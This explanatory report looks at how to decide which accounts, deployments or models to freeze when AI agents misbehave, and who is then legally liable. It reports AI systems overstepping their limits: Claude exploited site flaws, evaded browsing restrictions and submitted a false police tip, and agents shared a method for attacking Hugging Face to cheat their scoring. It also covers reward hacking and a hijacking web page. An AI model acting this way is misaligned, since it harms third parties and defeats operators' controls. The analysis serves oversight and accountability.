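| Opus 4.7, accesses a real company's site | Added a banner on the site forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7, accesses a real company's site | Added a message from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

These are large effects for such small edits, and they are evidence against treating every copy of a model as equally dangerous. Two deployers could rent the same weights and see very different conduct because one wrote a clearer rule. The reminder to Mythos 5 also wore off within three turns, so even a good rule at the start of a long task may protect the customer only briefly.

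The weights still matter. With the standard instructions, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%, so the wording alone didn't cause the errors. These figures don't show that those models are generally more reliable judges, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about things that Claude models tend to care about.

### Real websites and a false police tip

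Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on live websites rather than with invented companies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

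The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On 18 July it was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form, saying it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

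The value of q for this incident depends on what counts as the same harm. Another copy doing the same job would visit different pages, very few of them police forms, so the chance of a second false murder tip was tiny. The chance that another copy would send false information through a live form was probably much higher. A deployer has to choose between these descriptions of the harm before estimating q, and the broader one usually seems more sensible because the type of form won't matter to the next victim.

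Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The habit appears in very different jobs, which suggests that it comes from training and that many copies have it. But we can't tell how often it occurs from a list of cases without also knowing how many other runs met a similar restriction and stopped.

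The company began changing its training, which should eventually affect the weights of new models. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That works immediately on every model in those evaluations, whether or not anyone understands why the model misbehaved, but it doesn't change whatever tendency customers' copies have.

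### One model, alone or in a team

The arrangement of the copies can also change their conduct. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model and doing the same tasks. In the team, a manager split the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. The study covered five Claude models and ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

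One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

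Results on the first task did not predict results on the second. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it if they did notice. Across the five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team's. Adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the difference to about four points. The explanation worked less well for the recommender. The AI model that classified the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced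 its judgments, although it had to support each judgment with a quotation.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification first and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to edit any file. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible did not close the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did having the coders review each other's work.

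Freezing an instance makes little sense for a fault like this, because each coder may have done its own part correctly and a replacement would probably leave the same gap. The deployment is the better unit. Every customer whose product organises its agents in the same way has the same weakness, while a customer who uses the model as a single agent may not. A developer that has tested a model only on its own would also know little about p for a team.

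### What passes between copies

None of these experiments depends on one customer's agent learning from another's, but in the Hugging Face attack, agents did learn from one another. About 58% of the agents that reached the message board joined the attack, compared with at most 3.5% of all agents launched, assuming there were at least 20,000. The board may not explain the whole difference.

The comparison doesn't show that messages on the board led agents to misbehave. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that came across the board while looking for a way to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks, so they already had a reason to break the rules. Even if the messages had influenced nobody, we would expect more misconduct among agents that reached the board than among those with tasks they could solve. The investigators analysed only agents that took part on the board, so they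 had no comparison group of agents that had impossible tasks but never found it. A fair test would give every agent the same task and let a random half of them see the board.

The way the attack developed is better evidence of the board's influence. One agent worked out how to get files from a Hugging Face server by uploading a malicious dataset, and within hours hundreds of agents were using the method, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation. Some agents ended their own runs to find out how the scoring worked and tell the others. An isolated copy might have been just as willing to cheat, but it would have had to discover the upload method and how the scoring worked by itself.

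Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack helps to separate the effect of the notes from that of the weights. Each model faced a task that it couldn't complete honestly and could find a message board where other agents had explained how to attack Hugging Face. None of the eight production models attacked. Anthropic also tested a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in settings that encourage *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score), and this variant attacked in 38% of runs. So, at least in this simulation, the notes were not enough to make a model attack if it lacked that tendency. The variant also shows that two models with nearly the same name and origin can have very different values of p.

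Copies can also attack the same victim without communicating. In one of the real incidents that Anthropic examined, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company because its name nearly matched the fictional target's and a configuration error had left the runs with internet access. Anthropic found no sign of coordination. The company's security staff would have seen four similar break-ins and might reasonably have suspected an organised group.

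### Why laboratory rates are not estimates of q

A rate of 82% in a laboratory doesn't mean that q is 82%. Experimenters put every run in the tempting situation, which sets e at or near 1. They often search for scenarios that bring out bad behaviour, and in Anthropic's capture-the-flag test the auditor was trying to provoke it. Every run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm also included reasoning that the systems or people were fake, which they were.

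Outside these scenarios the figures are far lower. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for break-ins like the four incidents in its assessment. It found seven runs, all from those incidents. This isn't an estimate of q either, because most of the runs searched probably had no route to the internet and so couldn't do such harm.

Commercial safeguards also lower p. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Laboratory tests can also underestimate p, because they are too small to detect rare faults. A test of 20 runs would usually miss a fault that affects one customer in 200, but that fault would affect about five of the purchasing assistant's 1,000 customers.

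The units also differ, since laboratories count runs and q concerns customers. The purchasing assistant has five instances per customer on average. If each instance independently has a 1% chance of causing the harm, the chance that at least one of a customer's five instances causes it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If the five share a memory and always go wrong together, the chance stays at 1%.

A deployer could get a better estimate from the incident itself. It could estimate p by replaying a1's transcript a hundred times from just before the first fraudulent payment, with other customers' settings. It could then estimate e by searching its logs for other instances that had opened the same web page or received the same instruction. Replays are imperfect because the model is continuing a transcript in which things have already gone wrong, and another program is making up the replies it receives.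 But they can be quick, and they concern the specific fault being investigated.

### Which unit each kind of fault favours

When the fault lies in the weights, the evidence supports freezing only the version of the model that has it, and only in deployments that leave the fault exposed. Freezing the whole family would be hard to justify. When Anthropic replayed the moment when Opus 4.7 found the real company, Opus 4.7 held back about 17% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 82%. If the misconduct also shows up in replays with different instructions and tools, the case for freezing that version everywhere becomes much stronger.

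When the cause is a missing rule, an excessive permission or a badly organised team, the deployment is the natural unit of attribution. The edits to instructions and the experiments with teams both changed conduct a great deal while the weights stayed the same. The deployer may be able to fix such a fault within hours, which would lower q without a long freeze.

When a stolen password or a set of instructions is spreading, the instances to stop are the ones that could have read it, for example in shared notes. They may belong to several deployments and run on different models, while most other copies of the model that misbehaved may be harmless.

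If the customer told a1 to commit the fraud, a1's conduct is very weak evidence of what other customers' instances will do, because other people gave them different instructions. Replays might show that other copies would obey such an order too, but q would still be low unless other customers were likely to give one. That favours freezing the customer's account and leaving the rest of the deployment running.

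## Which accounts does each choice freeze?

Freezing "the customer's account" usually requires several firms to act, because each firm can close only the account it runs. In the invented example, the deployer can suspend a1 within seconds, but it can't stop a token from working at another firm's payment service. Whoever chooses a unit of attribution on the first night therefore has to know what each firm can switch off.

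### Five things that someone can freeze

| What to freeze | Who can freeze it | Nearest unit | What the freeze misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment token | The firm that requested it, the card network or the card's issuer | One customer at one deployer | The customer's other cards; the instances themselves, which keep running |
| Bank account | The bank, sometimes on a court's or government's order | Principal | Money that has already left |
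| API key | The service that issued it, or the account holder | Every instance that shares the key, often a whole deployment | Keys for other services |
| Cloud account | The hosting company; the account holder can also stop single machines | Anything from one instance to a deployment | Copies hosted elsewhere, and tokens that still work |
| Crypto wallet | An exchange, if it keeps the key; the issuers of some coins; otherwise nobody | Whoever has the private key | Coins that have moved to a new address |

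Freezing a principal's bank account also blocks payments unrelated to the agent, such as rent or, if the principal is a company, wages. Principals can limit this disruption by giving the agent a separate account with a small balance, which also caps what a hijacked agent can lose.

How many instances are affected by revoking an API key depends on whose key it is. If the developer revokes the key the purchasing assistant uses to call the model, all 5,000 instances lose access to the model at once. If a customer revokes a key that its own instances use to search a supplier's catalogue, only those instances lose access to the catalogue. Nearly half of organisations run agents on shared keys, as Otsuka and colleagues reported, so revoking one often stops more than people expect.

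Hosting gives the finest control, since an operator can stop a single process. Blycha and colleagues mention an NVIDIA safety platform that confines each agent to its own sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Closing the whole cloud account is less precise and may delete the logs and memory that investigators need. It is usually better to cut the machine's network connection and keep its disk.

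Anyone with a copy of a crypto wallet's private key can spend its coins. If an exchange keeps the key, it can freeze the balance much as a bank would. If the agent holds the key, no company can take it back, and if a fork copies the key, both branches can spend the whole balance. Some issuers can still freeze their coins. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed coin USDC, can blacklist an address so that the USDC there can't move. Nobody can do this with Bitcoin, so the customer's best hope is to move the coins to a new wallet before the agent or a thief does.

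### What Visa and Mastercard can cancel

An instruction is the narrowest thing that can be cancelled in Visa's scheme. After the customer approves a purchase, Visa checks that the agent's request for payment credentials matches the approved instruction and that the shop's charge matches the request. The deployer can cancel one instruction through Visa's software interface and leave the token in place for other purchases.

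The token covers more, because it stands for one customer's card at one deployer or intermediary, which has to supply the token's identifier whenever it asks for credentials. Cancelling the token should stop every instance that buys with that card through that deployer. If the customer has enrolled the same card with a competing agent, the competitor has its own token, which still works. Visa makes the firm that requested the token responsible for managing it over its lifetime, though the getting-started guide doesn't explain how to cancel one. Card issuers can generally also suspend a token without replacing the card.

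Visa can also act against a whole deployment. Agent providers have to register so that Visa can check their agents' signatures on requests for credentials. Removing a provider from the register would presumably cut off all its customers. It is less clear which accounts a block would freeze when one intermediary requests tokens for several brands. Each of the intermediary's calls includes an identifier for its relationship with the brand, so Visa may be able to block that brand alone. Blocking the intermediary would also cut off brands with no connection to the fraud.

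An agent may also have a second card to try. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* guide describes a single integration that connects businesses to several card networks. With such an integration, cancelling the customer's Visa token would leave a Mastercard token working.

Mastercard launched its own scheme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. In one of its examples, a small textile company's agent pays an overseas supplier with a virtual corporate card, a card number that exists only in software. Cancelling that number would stop the agent's payments without affecting the company's other cards.

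Mastercard controls deployments through registration. Agents must register and pass verification before they can make payments, according to the trade publication Electronic Payments International. Mastercard says shops can then admit approved agents and block other automated traffic in the network layer that delivers their web pages, without writing new code. An agent that lost its approval would be blocked from every shop that applies the check.

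Eco, another payments company, says Mastercard's token is bound to a specific agent identity and has limits for each session and each merchant. If that is right, a copied token would be of little use at a different shop. But the "agent identity" may refer to a registered product rather than a running copy. Mastercard then couldn't tell a1 from a2, and Visa probably couldn't either.

### AP2 relies mostly on expiry

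Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in. AP2 uses *mandates*, signed statements of what a user allows. To let an agent buy something unsupervised, the user signs an "open" mandate that lists the limits, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for the particular purchase.

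A sample open mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows an agent to buy one pair of gold trainers from one shop for up to $200 within an hour. The mandate is also tied to the agent's key, so a4 and x could not have used a copy without a1's key.

A mandate's short life achieves much of what a freeze would. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the earliest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, and AP2's *Agent Authorization* sets out no separate step for revoking a mandate. Even an hour is long enough for a fast fraud, but the spending limit still applies until the mandate expires. A mandate for recurring purchases, which AP2 also allows, could last for months and would need a proper cancellation procedure.

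AP2 suggests that the shopping agent provide a way for users to manage their active mandates. This seems the wrong place for the only off switch, because AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from hijacking an agent, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The control would have to be in a part of the application that the language model can't access. Wallets and card networks may also invalidate payment tokens they have already issued, though AP2 mentions this only for an agent that tries to use one mandate for several purchases.

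Wider freezes depend on who signed the mandate. If the user signs with a digital credential from a bank or another issuer, that credential can authorise many agents, and withdrawing it should stop the user from authorising new purchases through any of them. Alternatively, the agent's provider signs for all its users, and shops trust the provider's key. If shops stopped trusting that key, they would freeze the whole deployment.

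AP2 also has a milder measure. If a shop can't confirm that a purchase meets the user's limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve it in person. The agent can still search and fill baskets, but it can't spend alone. This check isn't meant for emergencies, but a deployer could use a similar one that way.

### Freezing the invented example

Suppose that x, the other customer's instance that received a1's token, also runs on the purchasing assistant.

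| Unit frozen | Instances affected | Customers affected | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 4 lose access to the account | 2 | All four keep running, and so does a3 |
| Customer | 20 stop | 1 | x keeps its own credentials |
| Deployment | 5,000 stop | 1,000 | The same model in other products |
| Model | 500,000 stop | 100,000 | Agents on other models |

Cancelling the token cuts off a1, a2, a4 and x from the account, whichever of them made the second payment. If a3 has its own token, it could still pay the false supplier in good faith.

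Freezing the customer stops a3 along with the other 19 instances. It leaves x running with its own customer's credentials. Whether x can also keep using the stolen token depends on who carries out the freeze. If the deployer suspends the customer but doesn't tell the payment service, the token still works, and x can still spend the frozen customer's money.

The deployer could instead cancel the token, suspend the customer and pause x. That stops 21 instances under two customers, including every instance that the lineage connects to the token or the false bank details. This is probably the best response here, but the deployer needs records showing that a4 passed the token to x.

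Only five of the 5,000 instances in the deployment have a recorded link to the fraud. Freezing all 5,000 makes sense only if the deployer suspects that the others will do the same thing or doesn't trust its records. Freezing the model is a hundred times wider, and the purchasing assistant's deployer can't do it alone, because the developer controls the other deployments. Freezing the model also doesn't cancel the token, so someone who had copied it could still use it with an agent on another model, or without AI, while 100,000 customers had no access to their agents.

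### When does it pay to widen a freeze?

Suppose the deployer has stopped the known offender and is deciding whether to freeze *N* more customers. Each has a probability *q* of causing the same harm during that period if left active, which the deployer must estimate from evidence such as replays and logs. Freezing a customer who would have offended prevents a loss of *H*, and freezing an innocent one causes a loss of *C*.

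On average, *qN* of these customers would offend and (1 − *q*)*N* would not. The expected gain from freezing them all is:

N × [qH − (1 − q)C]

This is positive when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*. Adding *qC* to both sides gives *q*(*C* + *H*) > *C*, so widening pays when:

q > C / (C + H)

The threshold no longer depends on *N*, so it is the same for ten customers as for ten thousand. If *H* is $50,000 and *C*, the loss to an innocent customer, is $200, the threshold is 200 / 50,200, or about 0.4%. If *C* is $2,000, the threshold rises to 2,000 / 52,000, or about 3.8%.

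Suppose *q* is 1% for the other 999 customers of the purchasing assistant. About ten of them would offend, so freezing all 999 accounts saves roughly $500,000. If the freeze costs each innocent customer $200, they lose just under $200,000 in total, and the freeze is worth it. If it costs each of them $2,000, they lose almost $2 million, and the deployer should not freeze the accounts.

For the hijacking web page described earlier, *q* was about 0.09%, which is below both thresholds. Freezing the whole deployment would then be worthwhile only if it cost each innocent customer less than about $45. Asking customers to approve every purchase might well cost less. If the extra approvals cost $5 per customer and stopped all the fraud, the threshold would be 0.01%. If they stopped half of it, *H* would fall to $25,000 and the threshold would still be only 0.02%. How much fraud they stop depends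 on its cause, because a customer may notice an unfamiliar supplier chosen by a hijacked agent but will approve fraud they ordered themselves.

*H* should include only losses that nobody can reverse. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", systems for undoing what an agent has done. If the bank can recover 90% of the money, *H* falls to $5,000, and the threshold at *C* = $200 rises from 0.4% to 3.8%. Better ways to reverse losses therefore justify freezing fewer accounts.

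The deployer and developer should estimate *q* separately for the customers that each wider freeze would add, because a combined average can be misleading. Suppose 60% of the deployment's other customers would offend, perhaps because of a badly written instruction, but only 0.1% of the 99,000 customers who use the model through other products would. Across both groups, *q* averages about 0.7%, which is above the 0.4% threshold and seems to justify freezing the model. But nearly all the benefit comes from freezing the deployment. Freezing the extra 99,000 customers would prevent about $5 million of fraud at a cost of nearly $20 million.

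They should also repeat the calculation as the freeze continues. A purchasing department may hardly notice two lost hours but miss a delivery after two days. Meanwhile, the investigators learn more about *q*. At each review, they should count only future harm and cost, since ending the freeze won't recover what customers have already lost.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule treats *C* as the same however many customers are frozen, which is unlikely when the freeze is large. A company that loses its purchasing agent can use a competitor's or phone the supplier, but if 100,000 companies do that on the same morning, the competitor's service may fail and suppliers may be unable to answer all the calls. Suppose each customer loses $200 plus two cents for every other customer frozen at the time. The loss per customer is about $220 when the deployment stops and $2,200 when the model stops,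 so the threshold rises from about 0.4% to 4.2%. Even 4.2% is too low for the model, because each added customer also increases the losses of those already frozen.

Averages can also hide the risk of ruin. If ten of a thousand customers are certain to offend, *q* is 1% and the expected loss is about $500,000. Both figures are the same if there is instead a 1% chance that a flaw in the weights makes all thousand offend together, but the loss could then reach $50 million, which could bankrupt the deployer and leave the victims uncompensated. If the harm is an attack on a hospital or a power grid, any dollar value for *H* is close to guesswork, so it may be reasonable to freeze at a *q* well below the threshold. Freezing calls for the same caution if hospitals depend on the agents it would stop.

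A freeze achieves less when offenders move to new accounts. If nine in ten of them resume the fraud elsewhere, the freeze saves an average of $5,000 per offender rather than $50,000, and the threshold at *C* = $200 rises to 3.8%. Honest customers mostly keep their accounts and wait, so a wide freeze can end up punishing the people least likely to evade it, unless the deployer also makes new accounts hard to open.

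The rule also assumes that whoever decides cares equally about both kinds of loss. A deployer that freezes its customers' accounts loses fees and angers those customers, while the stolen money may belong to somebody else's customers, so the deployer will tend to freeze too little. A card network that has to deal with every disputed payment may freeze too much. At least for the widest freezes, there is a good case for agreeing on the figures before an incident and letting someone other than the deployer apply them.

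### Grounding an aircraft, an airline or a type

Aviation regulators have long chosen between units in this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend the airworthiness certificate of a single aircraft, stop an airline from flying, or ground every aircraft of a type.

The airline ValuJet stopped flying in June 1996 under an agreement with the FAA, a month after one of its DC-9s crashed in Florida and killed 110 people. Inspectors had found serious problems with how it oversaw its maintenance. Other airlines kept flying DC-9s because the problems were ValuJet's. The equivalent for AI agents is to freeze one deployer's accounts while other deployers keep using the same model.

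With the Boeing 737 MAX, the suspected fault was in the design. After the first crash, in October 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash followed in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the type three days later, citing satellite data and wreckage that suggested the two crashes might share a cause. The grounding lasted 20 months.

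In January 2024, after a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until they passed an inspection. It did not ground MAX 9s that had a working door there, so the order covered more than one aircraft but less than the whole type. US rules for airworthiness directives set a similar test, whether an unsafe condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design, which is close to estimating *q*.

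A freeze on AI agents should likewise cover whatever shares the suspected part. If a payment tool is at fault, that may mean every deployment that uses the tool, regardless of model. This requires a list of which deployments contain which parts. The FAA could identify the 171 aircraft it grounded because manufacturers and airlines keep such records.

### Waymo's freeway ban and a software recall

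On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. A week later, its cars were still giving more than 500,000 rides a week on city streets, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

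California withdrew permission for one activity from every car, not only those that had misbehaved, presumably because the others ran similar software and would meet the same kind of closure. This covered all the vehicles likely to share the fault, and letting the fleet stay on the road kept *C* low.

A software recall covers the same cars but repairs them. The company notifies the owners and regulators, writes a correction and installs it, often by download. A recall is better than a ban once a correction exists. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of which had no fix yet. Until a fix arrives, only a restriction can prevent the fault from causing harm.

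A deployer can copy California by removing a permission before it removes an agent. The deployer could stop the purchasing assistant from paying suppliers that a customer has never used, for all 1,000 customers, but let it keep reordering from known ones. This would block payments to the false supplier with very little disruption to most businesses. It would not help if the fraud used a supplier that the customer already trusted.

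### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

Sanctions have to cover people who move their money into new companies. When the US Treasury blocks someone's property, Americans generally can't deal with it. Under guidance that the Treasury revised in August 2014, the block automatically extends to any entity in which blocked persons own 50 percent or more, even if the entity isn't on a sanctions list. Blocked persons' stakes are added together, so a company is blocked if two of them own 25 percent each. The rule also covers indirect ownership, so if a blocked person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, both companies are blocked.

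This removes much of the benefit of creating a new entity, because the freeze applies to it from the start. Deployers could write a similar rule into their terms, so that a freeze on a customer extends to any account the customer mostly pays for and any instance those accounts start. The rule would catch a fraudster's second account without a new investigation each time, but it would miss x, which belongs to someone else and only received a token.

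A clear threshold also makes it easier for people to stay just outside the rule. The Treasury's rule counts ownership, not control, so it doesn't cover a company that a blocked person runs but owns only 49 percent of, although the Treasury can still list that company by name. A fraudster could likewise get a friend to pay for the new account. Someone therefore needs the discretion to act on cases the automatic rule misses, and the rule works only if the firm checks who is paying.

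### Van Loon and code that nobody controls

The Treasury met a different limit on its powers when it sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. The Treasury said North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. Six users sued the Treasury over the sanctions.

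In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled for the users. The dispute concerned "immutable" smart contracts, blockchain programs that nobody can alter or remove. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a 2020 procedure that permanently gave up control of them. The court reasoned that owning property includes being able to keep others out. Because nobody could keep anyone from using these programs, the court held that they were not property the Treasury could block under the statute. It distinguished them from contracts that an operator could still change. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

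The decision interprets US sanctions law and doesn't settle how a court would treat an AI agent. But the contracts kept running throughout the sanctions, which shows why anyone choosing a unit to freeze should first check that a person or firm can switch it off. Nobody can recall open model weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, so freezing such a model would have little effect.

A running agent is easier to stop than an immutable contract because it needs a computer that somebody owns or rents. Investigators who can't freeze the weights can still ask the hosting company to stop the machine, exchanges to block withdrawals and shops to refuse the token. If the agent runs on its owner's hardware and has its own crypto wallet, they have to find the owner or work through the shops and exchanges where the agent tries to spend its money.

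## Who is legally responsible under each choice?

Courts hold *persons* responsible for harm done by AI systems, and that legal category includes companies but not models or running copies. An agent's owner is therefore someone a court can order to pay. Some scholars want to put duties on AI agents themselves, but under present law a finding that "the model did it" or "that instance did it" only helps to determine which person is liable.

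### From unit to person

| Unit blamed | Person who usually answers | Typical claim | How this could fit a1's fraudulent payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Careless training or testing; defective product | Training left a flaw that the developer should have found |
| Deployment | Deployer | Careless set-up; breach of contract; defective product | The deployer forgot to set a spending limit |
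| Instance | Whoever ran or instructed it | Depends on who that was | Somebody hijacked a1 through a web page |
| Principal | The principal | Agency or contract; fraud, if it ordered the harm | The customer told a1 to commit the fraud |

The instance is the hardest unit to match with a person. The deployer ran a1 on its servers, the customer gave it a task, and whoever hid instructions in the web page may have redirected it. If a court knows that a1 acted, it knows which transcript to read, but the transcript may implicate any of these people.

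The same party can also be responsible for several units. OpenAI was developer, deployer and principal in the Hugging Face attack, so it would be the defendant whether the model or the evaluation was blamed. But blaming the model would change what a plaintiff has to prove, for example that OpenAI trained the model carelessly and not just that it tested the model in an insecure sandbox. Courts can also find more than one party at fault, such as the deployer and the customer, and divide the loss between them.

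### What did the principal authorise?

Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, requires both the principal and the agent to be persons, and its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, but courts can still borrow the rules about authority.

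Suppose a customer tells a1 to spend up to $500 on printer paper, and a1 orders $3,000 worth. The customer gave no *actual authority* for that order. The supplier might still be able to enforce it if the customer had earlier told the supplier that a1 places orders on the customer's behalf and never mentioned a limit. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*. It depends on what the principal did or said, so a1 can't create it by assuring the supplier that it may spend $3,000. A customer who learns of the order and keeps the paper anyway has probably *ratified* the purchase and must pay.

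When a1 harms a stranger, the customer's liability depends on whether courts treat a1 like an employee or a tool. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. If courts treated a1 like an employee, the customer would have to pay for damage a1 did while buying supplies, even if the customer had done nothing wrong. If they treat it like a tool, the victim usually has to show that somebody made, set up or used it carelessly. The Restatement favours treating it like a tool. There is a case for treating it like an employee, since the customer chooses the tasks and benefits from them, but few customers can supervise an agent as closely as an employer supervises staff, and none of them trained it.

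In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Blycha and colleagues cite this argument as a failed attempt to shift blame to software. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim the bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812 including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is a clear example of a deployer being held liable for its deployment.

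In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him sue Workday itself, on the theory that the company became the employers' agent under discrimination law when they delegated part of their hiring to it. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. If courts accept this theory, a firm that supplies an AI tool may be liable along with the customer that uses it.

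### Who is bound by a contract that software made?

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law published its Model Law on Automated Contracting with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a template that binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended this one to all states in December 2024. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a second template, meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the UNCITRAL model law and similar texts.

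The model law assigns an action by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on, perhaps in the rules of a trading platform. If they have none, it assigns the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors may include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known about the particular order, and isn't exempt just because the result was unexpected.

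The guide describes attribution as linking the output to a person "to the exclusion of the system itself". It treats liability as a separate question, decided afterwards under other laws.

An optional article covers orders that nobody wanted. If a1 orders 10,000 chairs for an office of 12 people, the supplier can't rely on the order if the customer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that. A supplier who has dealt with this office before would almost certainly realise this. If a1 orders 15 chairs, the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the customer probably has to pay. The article also covers interference by third parties, so a false supplier who hijacked a1 could not enforce the resulting order.

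These rules cover little beyond the contract. They don't settle what the customer can claim from the deployer, and they don't help a third party such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with the agents' operator for the access the agents took.

They also leave out the state of mind that fraud and some kinds of mistake require. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a person's intentions from the system's design and the circumstances in which somebody switched it on, but left the matter to judges. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), where trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, Singapore's Court of Appeal took a similar approach and asked what the programmer had known and intended. That works for software with a handwritten pricing rule, but it will work less well for a1, because nobody wrote a rule telling it to pay a false supplier.

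### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires firms to take steps to make AI systems safe, and lets regulators fine those that don't. It doesn't itself give victims a claim for compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, but dropped it in 2025.

The Act has its own definition of "deployer". A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in the course of its work. The firm that sells the purchasing assistant is its provider, and the firm's business customers are deployers. The developer of the underlying weights is the provider of a general-purpose model. Julie, who buys shoes for herself, is neither a provider nor a deployer, because the Act leaves out personal use.

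Most duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must manage risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The purchasing assistant buys office supplies, so it probably isn't high-risk, and most of these duties would not apply to it.

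A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it, by modifying it substantially, or by using a system that wasn't high-risk for a high-risk purpose. For example, if a customer used the purchasing assistant to choose whom to interview from a folder of CVs, that customer could take on a provider's duties. The original provider would no longer be the provider of that particular system, though it would generally still have to cooperate and supply information.

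A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original safety assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. This test may miss changes that have large effects in practice. Lynch and colleagues found that rewording one sentence of the instructions can transform a model's conduct, but a provider that had planned for customers to edit their instructions could treat such a change as routine.

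The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that a firm becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few firms will come close to that, and the fine-tuning in Hao and Ho's experiment would fall far below it.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in many cases until December 2027, so they may not have governed an incident in 2026. The Act also excludes much of the testing that firms do before release, which could put much of what happens inside a developer's research environment outside its scope.

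### Defective software as a product

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person can get compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts will have to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release.

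Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed how that directive applies to software.

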